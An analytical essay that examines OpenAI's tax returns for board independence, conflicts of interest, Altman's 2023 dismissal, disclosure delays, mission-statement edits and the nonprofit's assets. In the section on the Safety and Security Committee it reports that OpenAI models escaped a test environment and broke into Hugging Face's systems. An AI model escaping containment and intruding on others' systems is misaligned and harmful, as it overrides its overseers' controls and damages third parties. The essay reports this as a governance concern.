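Two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files* on 18 June 2025, while OpenAI's board was overseeing the plan to restructure the company. The report draws on more than 200 sources and lists conflicts of interest as one of four main concerns. The Tech Oversight Project's press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), refers to board members with "significant potential conflicts of interest". Filonov writes in a summary for the news site Oninvest that the researchers doubted whether the independent directors were truly independent, because some had invested in companies that benefit from partnerships with OpenAI.

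Taylor and D'Angelo had the clearest outside interests in what OpenAI charged, which products it released and which markets it entered. Taylor co-founded and runs Sierra, which resells OpenAI's models to business customers, according to TechStory. D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer site Quora, whose app Poe gives users access to chatbots from OpenAI and its competitors.

These ties are consistent with the count of eight independent directors. Taylor would fail the independence test if he and other insiders together owned more than 35 percent of Sierra and Sierra's payments to an OpenAI company passed the threshold. The same applies to D'Angelo and Quora. The return doesn't give these figures or mention either company, because a charity reports only the number of independent directors and doesn't have to explain how it classified each one.

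The critics used a stricter standard, asking whether a director had something to gain from decisions about OpenAI's future. A 10 percent stake in a company that depends on OpenAI's models is enough to meet it, so by this standard Taylor and D'Angelo had a potential conflict. The returns contain no evidence about whether it influenced their votes.

Altman's interests have attracted more attention, although OpenAI evidently did not count him as independent. The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to him on 8 May about Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he personally invested $375 million in 2021. The committee's chairman, James Comer, cited a Wall Street Journal report that Altman had proposed OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation, increasing the paper value of Altman's stake.

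If one of OpenAI's companies had made such an investment in 2024, the investment would probably not have appeared on the charity's return. The charity would not have been the investor, so Schedule L would have covered the deal only if it gave Altman an excess benefit. The number of independent directors would not have changed either, because Altman already didn't count as independent as a paid executive.

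### Ties among the directors and officers

Line 2 of Part VI covers dealings between the directors and officers themselves. A charity must answer "Yes" if any two of them are related or have a business relationship. The IRS recognizes three kinds of business relationship:

- One person works for the other, or for an organization in which the other is a director, officer or owner of more than 35 percent.
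- They have done more than $10,000 of business with each other during the year, directly or through their companies, on terms not generally available to the public.
- Both are directors, officers or owners of more than 10 percent of the same business.

OpenAI answered "No" for 2024. That answer is consistent with Sierra's and Quora's dealings with OpenAI's companies, because the question is about links between two individuals, not between a director and the business.

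The "No" also does not rule out business ties between Altman and Brockman. According to the House Oversight Committee, evidence in the 2026 trial showed that Brockman held stakes in two start-ups that Altman had backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund. But Brockman left the nonprofit's board in November 2023, and line 2 covers only current directors, officers and key employees. Even for a current director, a shared investment counts only if both people own more than 10 percent or help run the business.

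The "No" is harder to reconcile with the relationship between Altman and Chris Clark. Clark, the charity's secretary and treasurer, worked mainly for related organizations. If Altman was an officer of the company that employed Clark, they had a business relationship by the first test, because the exemption for colleagues covers only employment by the charity itself. The return doesn't identify Clark's employer, so the answer may be right. Readers would have learned little from a "Yes" anyway, since it was well known that both men worked at OpenAI.

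### Complaints to regulators

The Midas Project filed a complaint with the IRS while OpenAI was still planning its restructuring. *IRS Complaint Alleges OpenAI CEO Conflicts Threaten Nonprofit Status*, a news summary, reports that the group objected to Altman's roles in both the nonprofit and the business. The group also named Taylor and D'Angelo among the directors with financial ties to companies that partner with OpenAI or benefit from it. It argued that these conflicts broke the rules against charities serving private interests.

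The complaint rested on the rule against improper private benefit, which is separate from the form's test of director independence. A charity can follow or break that rule with any number of independent directors, so the IRS could uphold the complaint without finding any error in Part VI. The complaint also could not have been challenging the 2024 count of independent directors, because OpenAI had not yet filed that return.

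In January 2024 the consumer group Public Citizen complained to California's attorney general that the nonprofit might no longer be serving its charitable function. If so, the attorney general should dissolve it, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2024), which cited as a precedent the 1990s conversion of Blue Cross of California, which created two charitable foundations with more than $3 billion.

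A later petition, available from the San Francisco Foundation, asked the attorney general to halt the restructuring and transfer OpenAI's charitable assets to one or more separate nonprofits under a "genuinely independent board of directors". More than 60 organizations have joined the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, which, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, wants to keep those assets for public purposes. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring in October 2025 after OpenAI agreed to conditions.

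OpenAI told California's attorney general in May 2025 that the nonprofit oversaw and controlled the company. That addresses the claim that the charity had lost control, but not the concerns about individual directors' investments. OpenAI's main public answer to those concerns is its audit committee, which oversees the conflict policy and consists "solely of independent directors", according to the 2024 return. If OpenAI used "independent" as the form defines it, a committee member could still own up to 35 percent of a major customer.

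Comer noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how it reviewed directors' and officers' conflicts of interest. On behalf of the House Oversight Committee, he requested a briefing, the OpenAI committee's records and every version of the conflict policy since 2015, all by 22 May 2026.

### A board that elects itself

The remaining questions at the start of Part VI cover who runs the charity and who can change the board. OpenAI answered "No" when asked whether it had handed management duties to an outside company or person. Related organizations did provide services to the charity, but for this question the IRS doesn't count administrative work such as payroll, or anything the charity's own officers do in that role.

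OpenAI also reported no significant diversion of assets. For a charity of its size, a diversion was significant if it exceeded 5 percent of gross receipts, or $34,564. Critics who say that OpenAI diverted charitable assets usually mean its move into a for-profit structure, which its board approved. The form doesn't count authorized transfers to a subsidiary at fair market value as diversions, so OpenAI's answer is relevant to their argument only if the charity received less than fair value.

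On its 2024 return, OpenAI reported one change to its governing documents, a new name, but it made that change ten months after the year ended. The IRS tells filers to report changes made before the end of the tax year, so on a strict reading OpenAI should have reported this one on its 2025 return.

OpenAI reported for both 2023 and 2024 that it had members with power over the board, and that these members were the directors themselves. The board therefore fills its own seats, and the directors, acting as members, approve its decisions.

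OpenAI could have answered "No" to all three questions about members under the IRS's definition. Directors don't count as members for this part of the form, and the right to elect the board doesn't count if the directors are the only members. This may explain why the answers for 2020 and 2023 differ, since the earlier "No" would have been right even if the bylaws were the same in both years. A reader who sees the later "Yes" but not Schedule O could think the board answers to a separate group of people.

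The returns show no outside body that can vote a director off the board. If a director's business interests became a problem, the other directors, a regulator or a court would have to act.

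## The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023: what the returns showed and when

On Friday, 17 November 2023, OpenAI announced that its board had removed Altman as chief executive and as a director because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took charge for two days. Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, then served until 29 November, when Altman returned as chief executive under a new board. Before his return, almost all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave. The central issues in the crisis were who sat on the board and who could overrule it. Part VI is meant to cover both, so the crisis is a good test of how soon and how fully the returns report a change in governance.

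### What a reader could look up at the time

An extension gave OpenAI until 15 November 2023, two days before the dismissal, to file its 2022 return. The public copy doesn't show when OpenAI signed it. Techyes' *A peek inside the black box that is OpenAI's finances* (2023), a news item from 12 December, describes the figures as "recently published by the IRS", so the return probably became public only after Altman was back. On the day of the dismissal, the newest public return was most likely the one for 2021. Its list of directors, as ProPublica reproduces it, includes Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, who had all left the board before the dismissal.

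The 2022 return would have misled a reader too. It reported nine directors at the end of 2022, six of them independent. Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd left between February and May 2023, and nobody replaced them. That left Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo and two other outside directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The departures reduced a simple majority from five votes to four, the number of directors other than Altman and Brockman. If the bylaws required only a simple majority, those four were enough to dismiss the chief executive, and nobody could have worked that out from the 2022 return.

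The same return was a better guide to who could overrule the board. OpenAI wrote that the nonprofit "governs and oversees all activities through its board" at the partnership that ran the business. Answering "Yes" to the questions about whether outsiders could appoint directors or approve decisions would have required an explanation, and OpenAI gave none. A careful reader could therefore conclude that Microsoft and the other investors had no formal say in who led OpenAI. However, the partnership described in the return was OpenAI LP, which OpenAI replaced with OpenAI Global LLC during 2023.

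OpenAI also used the 2022 return to add information missing from its earlier filings. It stated that a related organization had first granted profits interests in 2019, and that nine of the people listed on its 2020 return had taken part in the arrangement that year. On the 2020 return, signed in November 2021, OpenAI had wrongly answered "No" when asked whether anyone listed had taken part in such an arrangement. The correction became public about two years after the signing.

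### The 2023 return, a year later

Altman signed the 2023 return, the sworn record of his dismissal, on 13 November 2024, four days short of a year after the board dismissed him. OpenAI also named him on it as the person who kept its books. Chris Clark had held both roles on the previous return.

On Schedule O, OpenAI dated every arrival and departure.

| Director | Time on the board in 2023 |
|---|---|
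| Reid Hoffman | Until 6 February |
| Shivon Zilis | Until 25 February |
| Will Hurd | Until 31 May |
| Sam Altman, Greg Brockman | Until 19 November |
| Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley | Until 29 November |
| Bret Taylor (chair), Lawrence Summers | From 29 November |
| Adam D'Angelo | All year |

These entries let a reader reconstruct the board on any day of the year, but some of the dates are doubtful. The return lists Altman as leaving both posts on 19 November, but OpenAI's announcement gave the date as 17 November. The later date leaves no gap before Shear's appointment. Murati isn't listed, although even two days as the charity's top executive would have required it. OpenAI listed Shear as the charity's chief executive, which weakens any argument that it omitted Murati because she ran only the company.

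The summary figures are more misleading than the dates. At the end of 2023 the board had three members, all independent by the form's test, so the independent share had risen from 67 percent to 100 percent. A ranking of charities by that share would have given OpenAI a perfect score for 2023, even though its board collapsed that year.

Several smaller entries do add to the public record:

- OpenAI answered "No" when asked whether anyone on the list had received a severance payment. Neither Altman nor the departing directors took money to leave, unless the answer is false.
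- It answered "Yes" when asked whether the board had documented its meetings and written decisions at the time. A written record of the vote on Altman should therefore exist, although outsiders have no right to see it.
- The charity paid Shear $3,720. That is exactly three weeks at California's minimum for salaried managers in 2023: $15.50 × 2 × 40 hours × 3 weeks.
- It reported legal fees of $7,685 for 2023, and none for 2024. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI and finished in March 2024, so the companies presumably paid for the review.

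OpenAI reported no significant change to its governing documents. If that is correct, the new directors took over under the old rules. The return gives no reason for Altman's dismissal or reinstatement. It also omits the non-voting observer's seat that Microsoft obtained when he came back, because the form counts only voting directors. OpenAI broke no rule by leaving out this information, since the form has no line for it.

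### Measuring the delay

The table covers four changes in OpenAI's governance. Where the signing or release date is unknown, it gives the last day OpenAI could file on time.

| Event | Return | Signed | Public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit arm, March 2019 | 2019 | Unknown, due by 16 November 2020 | Unknown | About 20 months to the deadline |
| Dismissal, 17 November 2023 | 2023 | 13 November 2024 | Unknown | 12 months to signature |
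| Safety and Security Committee, May 2024 | 2024 | 17 November 2025 | Unknown | About 18 months to signature |
| Restructuring, 28 October 2025 | 2025 | Unknown, due by 16 November 2026 | Press report, 1 December 2026 | 13 months to the report |

The date in the last row comes from AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI Foundation becomes largest U.S. charity with $167 billion in assets* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times article about the 2025 return.

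The delay for any event has four parts:

months left in the year + 4.5 months to the ordinary deadline + extension + release time

The first two parts follow from the calendar, and a charity can shorten them only by filing early. Together they last four and a half months for an event on 31 December and sixteen and a half for one on 1 January. Because the dismissal came late in the year, they account for only six months of its twelve-month delay, compared with fourteen of the twenty months for the for-profit arm.

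OpenAI chooses to extend its filing deadline. It filed its 2018 return on 15 November 2019, according to Siviq, and has signed in November in every later year with a known date. Extensions are legal and common among large charities, but each one adds about six months to the delay. If OpenAI had filed by the ordinary deadline in May 2024, the public could have read its account of the dismissal while the new board was still settling in.

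Release time varies the most. If OpenAI filed its 2022 return at the deadline, the IRS published it within four weeks. The Times had the 2025 return about two weeks after the deadline, though it may have got a copy from OpenAI. Databases can be much slower. According to the update log on its page *Program areas at OpenAI*, Cause IQ, a commercial database of nonprofits, added the 2020 return on 1 July 2023, more than 19 months after OpenAI signed it. It added the 2021 return on 16 July 2023, about eight months after OpenAI signed that one.

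The IRS isn't solely responsible for those gaps. In May 2023, Mark Harris of TechCrunch published totals through 2021, two months before Cause IQ posted the 2021 return. ProPublica doesn't record when each return arrived, so many cells in the table are marked "unknown".

MuckRock's *Vermont Public Records Act Request* (2022) shows one attempt to get around the databases. In December 2022 someone used MuckRock, a service for filing public records requests, to ask Vermont's attorney general for OpenAI's latest Form 990. Vermont was unlikely to have a copy, because OpenAI doesn't list it among the states that require one. Writing to OpenAI, which had signed its 2021 return the month before, would have been more direct. Asking a charity directly can avoid most of the release time, but not the year or more that comes before it.

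The shortest delay between an event and its disclosure in OpenAI's returns was accidental. OpenAI reported the nonprofit's new name twenty days after the change, in the 2024 return, where it arguably didn't belong. The restructuring that took effect on the same day could not be reported until the 2025 return.

### Who can halt a model release

The Safety and Security Committee might be OpenAI's most important governance body for anyone worried about dangerous models. In its 2024 return, OpenAI mentions the committee only in Part III, the account of the year's activities, between an early look at the video model Sora and the free release of o1-mini. OpenAI says there that the nonprofit formed the committee to "oversee critical safety and security measures" and that Zico Kolter chairs it. Over 90 days the committee made recommendations in five areas, including independent governance, security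 and transparency, and OpenAI adopted them.

OpenAI did not state whether the safety committee could stop a release, and the form did not require it to. Part VI requires an explanation if the board has given broad authority to an executive committee or similar committee. OpenAI gave none, so it evidently didn't think the safety committee qualified. The requirement mainly covers committees that can act for the board across much of its work, and a committee with one decisive power could fall outside it.

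The omission became more important after the restructuring. To win the consent of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit's committee would oversee safety at the new corporation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a September update from a campaign critical of the restructuring, says this effectively gives the committee a right of approval, including the power to halt releases. It also says OpenAI has never published its definition of the "safety and security" decisions this right covers.

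There is some evidence that the committee has used its power. Kolter testified at the 2026 trial that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for more information had caused a delay on many other occasions. He reported no pushback from the company. His testimony doesn't show which models were involved or what worried the committee.

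The campaign's doubts come largely from an incident that summer. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. Not For Private Gain replied that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures, and asked OpenAI to publish the board's written consent setting out the committee's authority.

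The campaign also found no public sign that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The returns modestly support this finding. In 2024 the nonprofit had one employee, and Kolter worked an estimated five hours a week for it. Those figures predate both the restructuring and the incident, and the company's own staff may help the committee. But five hours a week is very little time to review a leading AI lab's release decisions, let alone notice a problem that the company's staff had missed.

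The return for 2026, the year of the incident, isn't due until 15 November 2027 if OpenAI takes its usual extension. Even then, OpenAI won't have to mention the incident or say whether the committee met about it. The form covers whether a board keeps minutes, but not how directors voted or why, and it doesn't require any nonprofit to report who can stop a dangerous activity.

### Faster sources, and what the return adds

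OpenAI announced the dismissal the day it happened, and announced the for-profit arm, the safety committee and the restructuring long before any return covered them. Company statements are the fastest source, but the company decides what goes into them. The November 2023 announcement gave one sentence of explanation, which left even close observers guessing what Altman had supposedly concealed.

Court records can appear later than tax returns. Kolter testified almost two years after OpenAI formed the committee and several months after Altman signed the return that mentions it. But lawyers can ask follow-up questions, and Kolter's answers, which the public heard only because Musk had sued, revealed more about the committee's power than the return did.

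Leaks depend on someone willing to take the risk, but they can be faster. The business's audited accounts for 2025 leaked in June 2026, about five months before the press reported on the nonprofit's return for that year.

Nonprofits like OpenAI file Form 990 every year, whether or not anyone sues or leaks, and must answer the same questions each time. OpenAI had little reason to issue a statement about severance pay in 2023, but the form required an answer, and Altman had to sign the return under penalty of perjury. The return also records an account of events that people can later compare with testimony and documents. The date of Altman's removal is a small example. If the board's minutes ever become public, they should show whether he left on 17 November, as OpenAI announced at the time, or on 19 November, as he later swore in the return.

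## The changing mission statement and the 2016 application for exemption

OpenAI states its mission twice in each return, on the first page and at the start of Part III. It has used six versions of the statement in nine returns. The wording drew little attention until February 2026, when two people independently compared the returns. One of them, the programmer Simon Willison (2026), copied the text from each return on ProPublica's site for *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* and arranged the versions so that readers could see every edit.

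| Return | Main aim | Wording on safety | Open sharing of plans | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, 2017 | Advance "digital intelligence" in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" | "Help the world build safe AI technology" | Yes | Yes |
| 2018, 2019 | The same | The same | No | Yes |
| 2020 | The same, without "as a whole" | The same | No | Yes |
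| 2021 | "Build general-purpose artificial intelligence that benefits humanity" | "Develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | No | Yes |
| 2022, 2023 | The same, but "safely benefits humanity" | The same, plus "safely" | No | Yes |
| 2024 | "Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | None | No | No |

Openness was the first goal OpenAI dropped from its mission statement. In 2016 it wrote that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". It left this out of the 2018 return, which it signed in November 2019, eight months after announcing its for-profit arm.

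OpenAI had previously wanted to help the world build safe AI, but in 2021 it rewrote its mission statement to make developing and deploying safe AI itself "the companys goal". "The company" is an odd way for a charity to refer to itself, and OpenAI changed "the companys" to "our" a year later.

### The missing "safely"

Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed that the mission statement on OpenAI's 2024 Form 990 no longer included "safely" or the phrase about financial return. In an article for The Conversation, he argued that the changes "explicitly signal" that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of the safety of its products. He connected them with the restructuring, which was meant to attract investors, and with lawsuits that blame OpenAI's products for deaths and psychological harm. He also warned that it would be hard to hold the foundation's and the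 company's boards accountable for safety if neither organization's mission mentioned it.

Claims Journal (2026), an insurance trade publication, also ran Ebrahim's article on 17 February. Six days later, Fortune (2026) reported six changes to the mission and wrote that the last mention of safety had disappeared in "the 2025 form". Willison's compilation shows six versions but only five changes, and the form was the 2024 return, which OpenAI signed in 2025.

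The word "safely" appeared in only two returns, those for 2022 and 2023, although the coverage could suggest that it had been in every return before 2024. The 2021 wording, which the data site Intellispect reproduces, has "benefits humanity" without it. OpenAI therefore added the word in 2023, after releasing ChatGPT, and dropped it two years later. But Ebrahim was right that something had changed, because all eight returns from 2016 to 2023 mentioned "safe AI technology", and the 2024 return is the first in which OpenAI's stated mission doesn't refer to safety at all.

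### An old sentence in a new place

The mission statement that replaced the old one in OpenAI's 2024 return is the same as the sentence in its 2018 Charter, except that it omits the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Charter gives OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

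For years, OpenAI stated a different mission in its tax returns from the one in its Charter. In the 2018 return, according to Siviq's copy of the data, it listed the Charter among the year's achievements but kept the older mission line. In the 2020 return, it referred to "digital intelligence" in the mission line but described its mission as developing AGI "that benefits humanity" in the account of activities below. The 2024 return may simply have brought the tax wording into line with the Charter.

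A weakness of this explanation is that OpenAI copied one sentence of the Charter into the return but left out the next, in which it says it will try to build "safe and beneficial AGI".

Still, OpenAI discussed safety elsewhere in the 2024 return. In Part III, it says it formed the Safety and Security Committee because it recognized the importance of building AI that "safely benefits humanity", the phrase it had removed from the mission line. The words "safe", "safely" and "safety" appear eleven times in that account, compared with three in the 2023 return. Most of these mentions describe past work, so they don't resolve Ebrahim's concern about accountability, but they make it unlikely that OpenAI was trying to stop talking about safety.

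The new wording also suits the charity better, because a nonprofit with one employee might "ensure" that the companies it controls build general-purpose AI for everyone's benefit, but it doesn't build the AI itself.

The date of the change is uncertain too. Altman signed the 2024 return on 17 November 2025, twenty days after the restructuring, and its first page has the charity's new name and a web address for the foundation. The mission line may therefore also describe the charity at the time of signing. The returns show only that OpenAI changed the line between signing the 2023 return, in November 2024, and signing this one.

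That timing fits Ebrahim's account, which ties the new wording to the restructuring, but it also fits a more mundane explanation. The attorneys general required the new for-profit company to adopt the charity's mission in its certificate of incorporation, according to Not For Private Gain, the campaign against the restructuring. That gave OpenAI a good reason to use the same wording everywhere.

Ebrahim's article also cites Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, but the disbanding is weak evidence of a change in priorities. The team had only seven employees, and OpenAI moved them all to other teams. OpenAI had created the team in September 2024 to promote the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, so it was already using the supposedly new mission two months before Altman signed a return with "safely" in it.

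The deletion of the phrase about money supports Ebrahim's argument better than the deletion of "safely" does. OpenAI had declared itself "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" in eight consecutive tax returns, while "safely" appeared in only two. The Charter's mission sentence doesn't include the phrase about money, so OpenAI could also have deleted it to make the wording consistent. But OpenAI dropped it just as it ended the caps on investors' profits, when the phrase would have been hardest to defend.

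An earlier deletion, which Ebrahim doesn't mention, also supports his argument. In its 2022 return, OpenAI wrote that its related organizations were legally bound to pursue the mission, "such as following uncompromised principles of safety and broad benefit". In the 2023 return, OpenAI kept the legal duty but cut the words about safety. Altman signed that return two months after confirming that OpenAI was considering a new structure. The duty may have been the same in practice, because the mission still included "safely" that year.

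The returns show that OpenAI stopped describing itself as free from financial pressure at about the time it made itself more attractive to investors. They don't show that it began to take fewer precautions with its models. Evidence for that would have to come from its decisions, such as which releases it delayed or rushed.

### What legally binds the charity

Willison wrote that the mission line has "actual legal weight" because the IRS can use it to judge whether the charity is keeping to its mission and deserves its exemption. This is partly true, since the line is part of a sworn return and the IRS could cite it as evidence of what the charity believes its purpose is.

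A charity's legal purpose is stated in its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates it under state law. To be tax-exempt, a charity needs a certificate that limits it to exempt purposes, and its activities must serve those purposes. Deleting a word from the mission statement on Form 990 changes neither the certificate nor the activities. A charity that did dangerous or selfish things could lose its exemption regardless of its mission statement.

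The original certificate, from December 2015, is attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit filed with California's charity registry. The certificate gives OpenAI's specific purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The technology was to benefit the public, and OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The certificate rules out private gain but does not mention safety.

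Another clause "irrevocably" dedicates the charity's property to these purposes. State attorneys general can enforce such a restriction in court, which makes it far more powerful than the mission line.

OpenAI later rewrote the purpose. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, published while the restructuring was still a proposal, quotes the amended version, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The new mission line was therefore already the charity's legal purpose before the restructuring. The campaign based its case on that purpose, arguing that ending nonprofit control would threaten it. Ebrahim saw the wording as a retreat from safety, but these critics saw it as the best legal argument against the restructuring.

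On its 2024 return, OpenAI listed its new name as the only change to its governing documents. If that answer is complete, OpenAI changed the wording of its mission on the tax return but not its legal purpose.

Under the 2016 bylaws, which are part of the same California filing, the serving directors are the charity's members, and the members vote on any amendment to the certificate. No separate membership could therefore block the directors from changing the charity's purpose, though a change would not necessarily free property the charity already held for the old one.

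The bylaws also help explain OpenAI's conflicting answers about members for 2020 and 2023. The directors had been members since January 2016, so the rule was probably the same in both years. But the original certificate states that the corporation "shall not have any members", which may be the source of the 2020 answer.

OpenAI refused to give WIRED its governing documents in December 2023, but California's registry had received early versions in August 2017. They were out of date by the time WIRED asked. For example, those bylaws allow no more than seven directors, but OpenAI reported eight for 2018.

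The exact wording of the mission has mattered more since the restructuring. Not For Private Gain says that under the terms, the for-profit company's directors must consider only the charitable mission when they decide safety and security issues. Ebrahim objects that this mission doesn't mention safety. OpenAI could reply that the mission already requires safety, because a system that caused a catastrophe would not benefit all of humanity.

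That reply is convincing for the largest dangers, but less so for a chatbot that seriously harms a small number of users and helps hundreds of millions. A director could argue that such a product still benefits humanity, and a critic would find it easier to disagree if the mission statement still included the word "safely".

Ebrahim is less persuasive when he equates the foundation's 26 percent stake in the company with losing nearly three quarters of its control. Fortune went further, writing that the foundation "ceded 74% control". Ebrahim himself points out that the foundation appoints all the company's directors, a power that can give it control with far less than half of the shares. His concern that almost the same people sit on both boards is more serious, because this overlap leaves the directors largely overseeing themselves.

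### What OpenAI told the IRS in 2016

OpenAI applied for tax exemption on 1 September 2016. The IRS approved the application nine weeks later and made the exemption effective from the day OpenAI was incorporated. OpenAI gave the application to the Associated Press in 2024, and ABC News published the AP's article.

The goal in the application matches the first sentence of the 2016 mission line, including the phrase about financial return. OpenAI planned to train an AI agent to solve a wide variety of games and to build a robot that could do housework. It also hoped to develop technology that could "follow complex instructions in natural language", which describes ChatGPT, released six years later, fairly well.

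The application also mentions a $10 million loan from Altman. The 2016 return lists him as the lender of only $3.75 million, so he may have promised the larger sum and lent part of it.

OpenAI's business plans changed more than its research plans. In its 2016 application, it indicated that it would not enter joint ventures with for-profit organizations and wrote that it did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment". It also promised to make its research freely available and to release software under open-source licenses. Within three years it had set up a for-profit arm, which investors valued at $157 billion by 2024.

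Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told the Associated Press that the organization's missions and goals had not changed, though how it pursued them had evolved with the technology. She said OpenAI now thought the best way to achieve its mission was to develop products, many of them free, that help people solve problems, and that commercial partnerships had also helped. In a later version of the article, published by The Himalayan Times, she added that the nonprofit itself carries out no commercial activities.

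OpenAI's nonprofit reported on its Form 990 for 2024 that it had no revenue from selling services or from an unrelated business. But it also listed the OpenAI companies' products among its achievements. In effect, OpenAI credits the charity with ChatGPT's public benefits without treating the sales as the charity's own.

A charity doesn't break the law just by departing from the plans in its application. Andrew Steinberg, the nonprofit lawyer the Associated Press consulted, said OpenAI's application looked typical. He said the IRS had no information about the later structure when it reviewed the application, but "that's okay because that may have developed later".

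The application still matters because a charity can rely on its exemption letter only while its character, purposes and methods of operation remain substantially the same. After a major change, it keeps its exemption unless the IRS revokes it, but it may have to defend its new activities on their merits rather than rely on the letter. Nonprofit experts told the Associated Press that OpenAI had worked hard to comply with the rules, but some lawyers wondered whether its main activities still advanced its charitable mission and whether private individuals were benefiting.

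Bourgeois's claim in October 2024 that the mission had not changed was easier to defend then than it is now. Every version has included the aim of benefiting humanity, but in November 2025 Altman signed a return that left out the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which OpenAI had used in the application. The claim was already doubtful about openness in 2024, because OpenAI had told the IRS that regularly sharing its research with the public was "central to the mission" but had not mentioned openness in the mission line since the 2017 return.

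## From $14.7 million to $167 billion: assets and grants in the returns

The OpenAI nonprofit's total assets rose from $14,665,036 on 31 December 2024 to about $167 billion a year later. The later figure comes from its 2025 return, which the New York Times obtained and reported on in early December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), the total consists of about $140.2 billion in shares of OpenAI's for-profit company and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. The Chinese news item *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (凤凰网, 2026) ranks the nonprofit as the largest US charity by assets, ahead of Harvard and the Gates Foundation.

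Most of the roughly 11,000-fold difference comes from what the nonprofit owned on each date and whether it put a value on those assets, not from a year of growth in the business.

### A holding worth nothing on paper

The 2024 balance sheet is short.

| Assets | Start of 2024 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $20,742,381 | $14,088,973 |
| Equipment | $93,732 | $0 |
| Intangible assets | $233,142 | $233,142 |
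| Other assets | $1,608,998 | $342,921 |
| Investments | None | $0 |
| Total | $22,678,253 | $14,665,036 |

Investors had valued the business at $157 billion that October, according to ABC News, and the nonprofit was entitled to all profits above the caps on investors and employees. Yet OpenAI entered zero on all three lines for investments.

Valuing the nonprofit's interest in the partnership at zero may have been correct accounting. Balance sheets often record an asset at what the owner gave for it rather than at its market value. The nonprofit received its interest in exchange for assets it contributed to the partnership, probably in 2019. If those assets were mainly research and software that it had already expensed, their book value was close to zero. The right to profits above the caps was also very hard to value, since it might never pay out.

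The form has a place to explain such choices, but OpenAI didn't have to use it. On Schedule D, a charity reports its unlisted shares and similar holdings and states whether it valued them at cost or at year-end market value. This is required only if the amount on the balance sheet is at least 5 percent of total assets, a threshold of about $733,000 for OpenAI. A holding recorded at zero can't reach that threshold, however valuable it is.

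OpenAI reported assets of $18.8 million at the start of 2023 and $22.7 million at the end, after receiving $5 million in contributions that year. In 2024 the nonprofit spent $7,084,037 more than it received. At that rate, its remaining net assets of $14,048,303 would have lasted about two years.

Even the cash entry looks slightly wrong. OpenAI put all its cash on the line for accounts that pay no interest, but reported $686,838 of investment income and no investments. That income is about 3.9 percent of the average cash balance, which is what a savings account or money market fund might have paid. The cash probably belonged one line lower, though moving it wouldn't change the total.

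### Restructuring, valuation and accounting

In October 2025 the nonprofit gave up its claim on profits above the caps and received ordinary shares. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts its stake at 26 percent, worth about $130 billion when the deal closed. The nonprofit also received a warrant, a contract that can entitle it to more shares later. *OpenAI Foundation* (Νιάκα, 2026) points out that the 26 percent does not include the $26.8 billion in share rights.

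We can estimate how much of the increase came from the company's rising value by supposing that the nonprofit had already owned 26 percent in October 2024.

| Part of the increase | Amount |
|---|---|
| 26 percent of the company at $157 billion | $40.8 billion |
| Rise in the stake's value up to the closing on 28 October 2025 | $89.2 billion |
| Rise from the closing to 31 December 2025 | $10.2 billion |
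| Rights to further shares | $26.8 billion |
| Total | $167.0 billion |

The company's rising valuation therefore explains about $99 billion, or 60 percent. Almost all of that rise came before the nonprofit owned any ordinary shares, and some of it reflects cash that investors paid into the company in the meantime. Rounding in the $130 billion could account for part of the last $10.2 billion.

The effects of accounting and restructuring are harder to separate, because the 2024 return gives no value for the old claim on profits. If that claim was worth about $40.8 billion at the end of 2024, the first row of the table reflects only an accounting change, in which the nonprofit began to record something it already had. If the claim was worth less, the restructuring made the nonprofit richer, and if it was worth more, the nonprofit gave up value in the year its balance sheet grew by $167 billion.

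The restructuring created the warrant, but its value is an estimate. The foundation receives shares only if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires growth of about 16.6 percent a year until 2040. It receives more shares the further the price is above that level. The warrant's value today therefore depends on how likely the valuer considers such exceptional growth, and two competent valuers could differ by billions of dollars.

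OpenAI probably had to complete Schedule D for 2025, because the holdings now make up nearly all of the charity's assets. The schedule has separate lines for closely held shares and for financial derivatives, which could include the warrant. The news coverage gives the amounts but not the valuation method, which matters more here than on most charities' returns.

### What a $539 billion company means for the foundation

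The value of the shares implies a value for the whole company:

$140.2 billion ÷ 0.26 = about $539 billion

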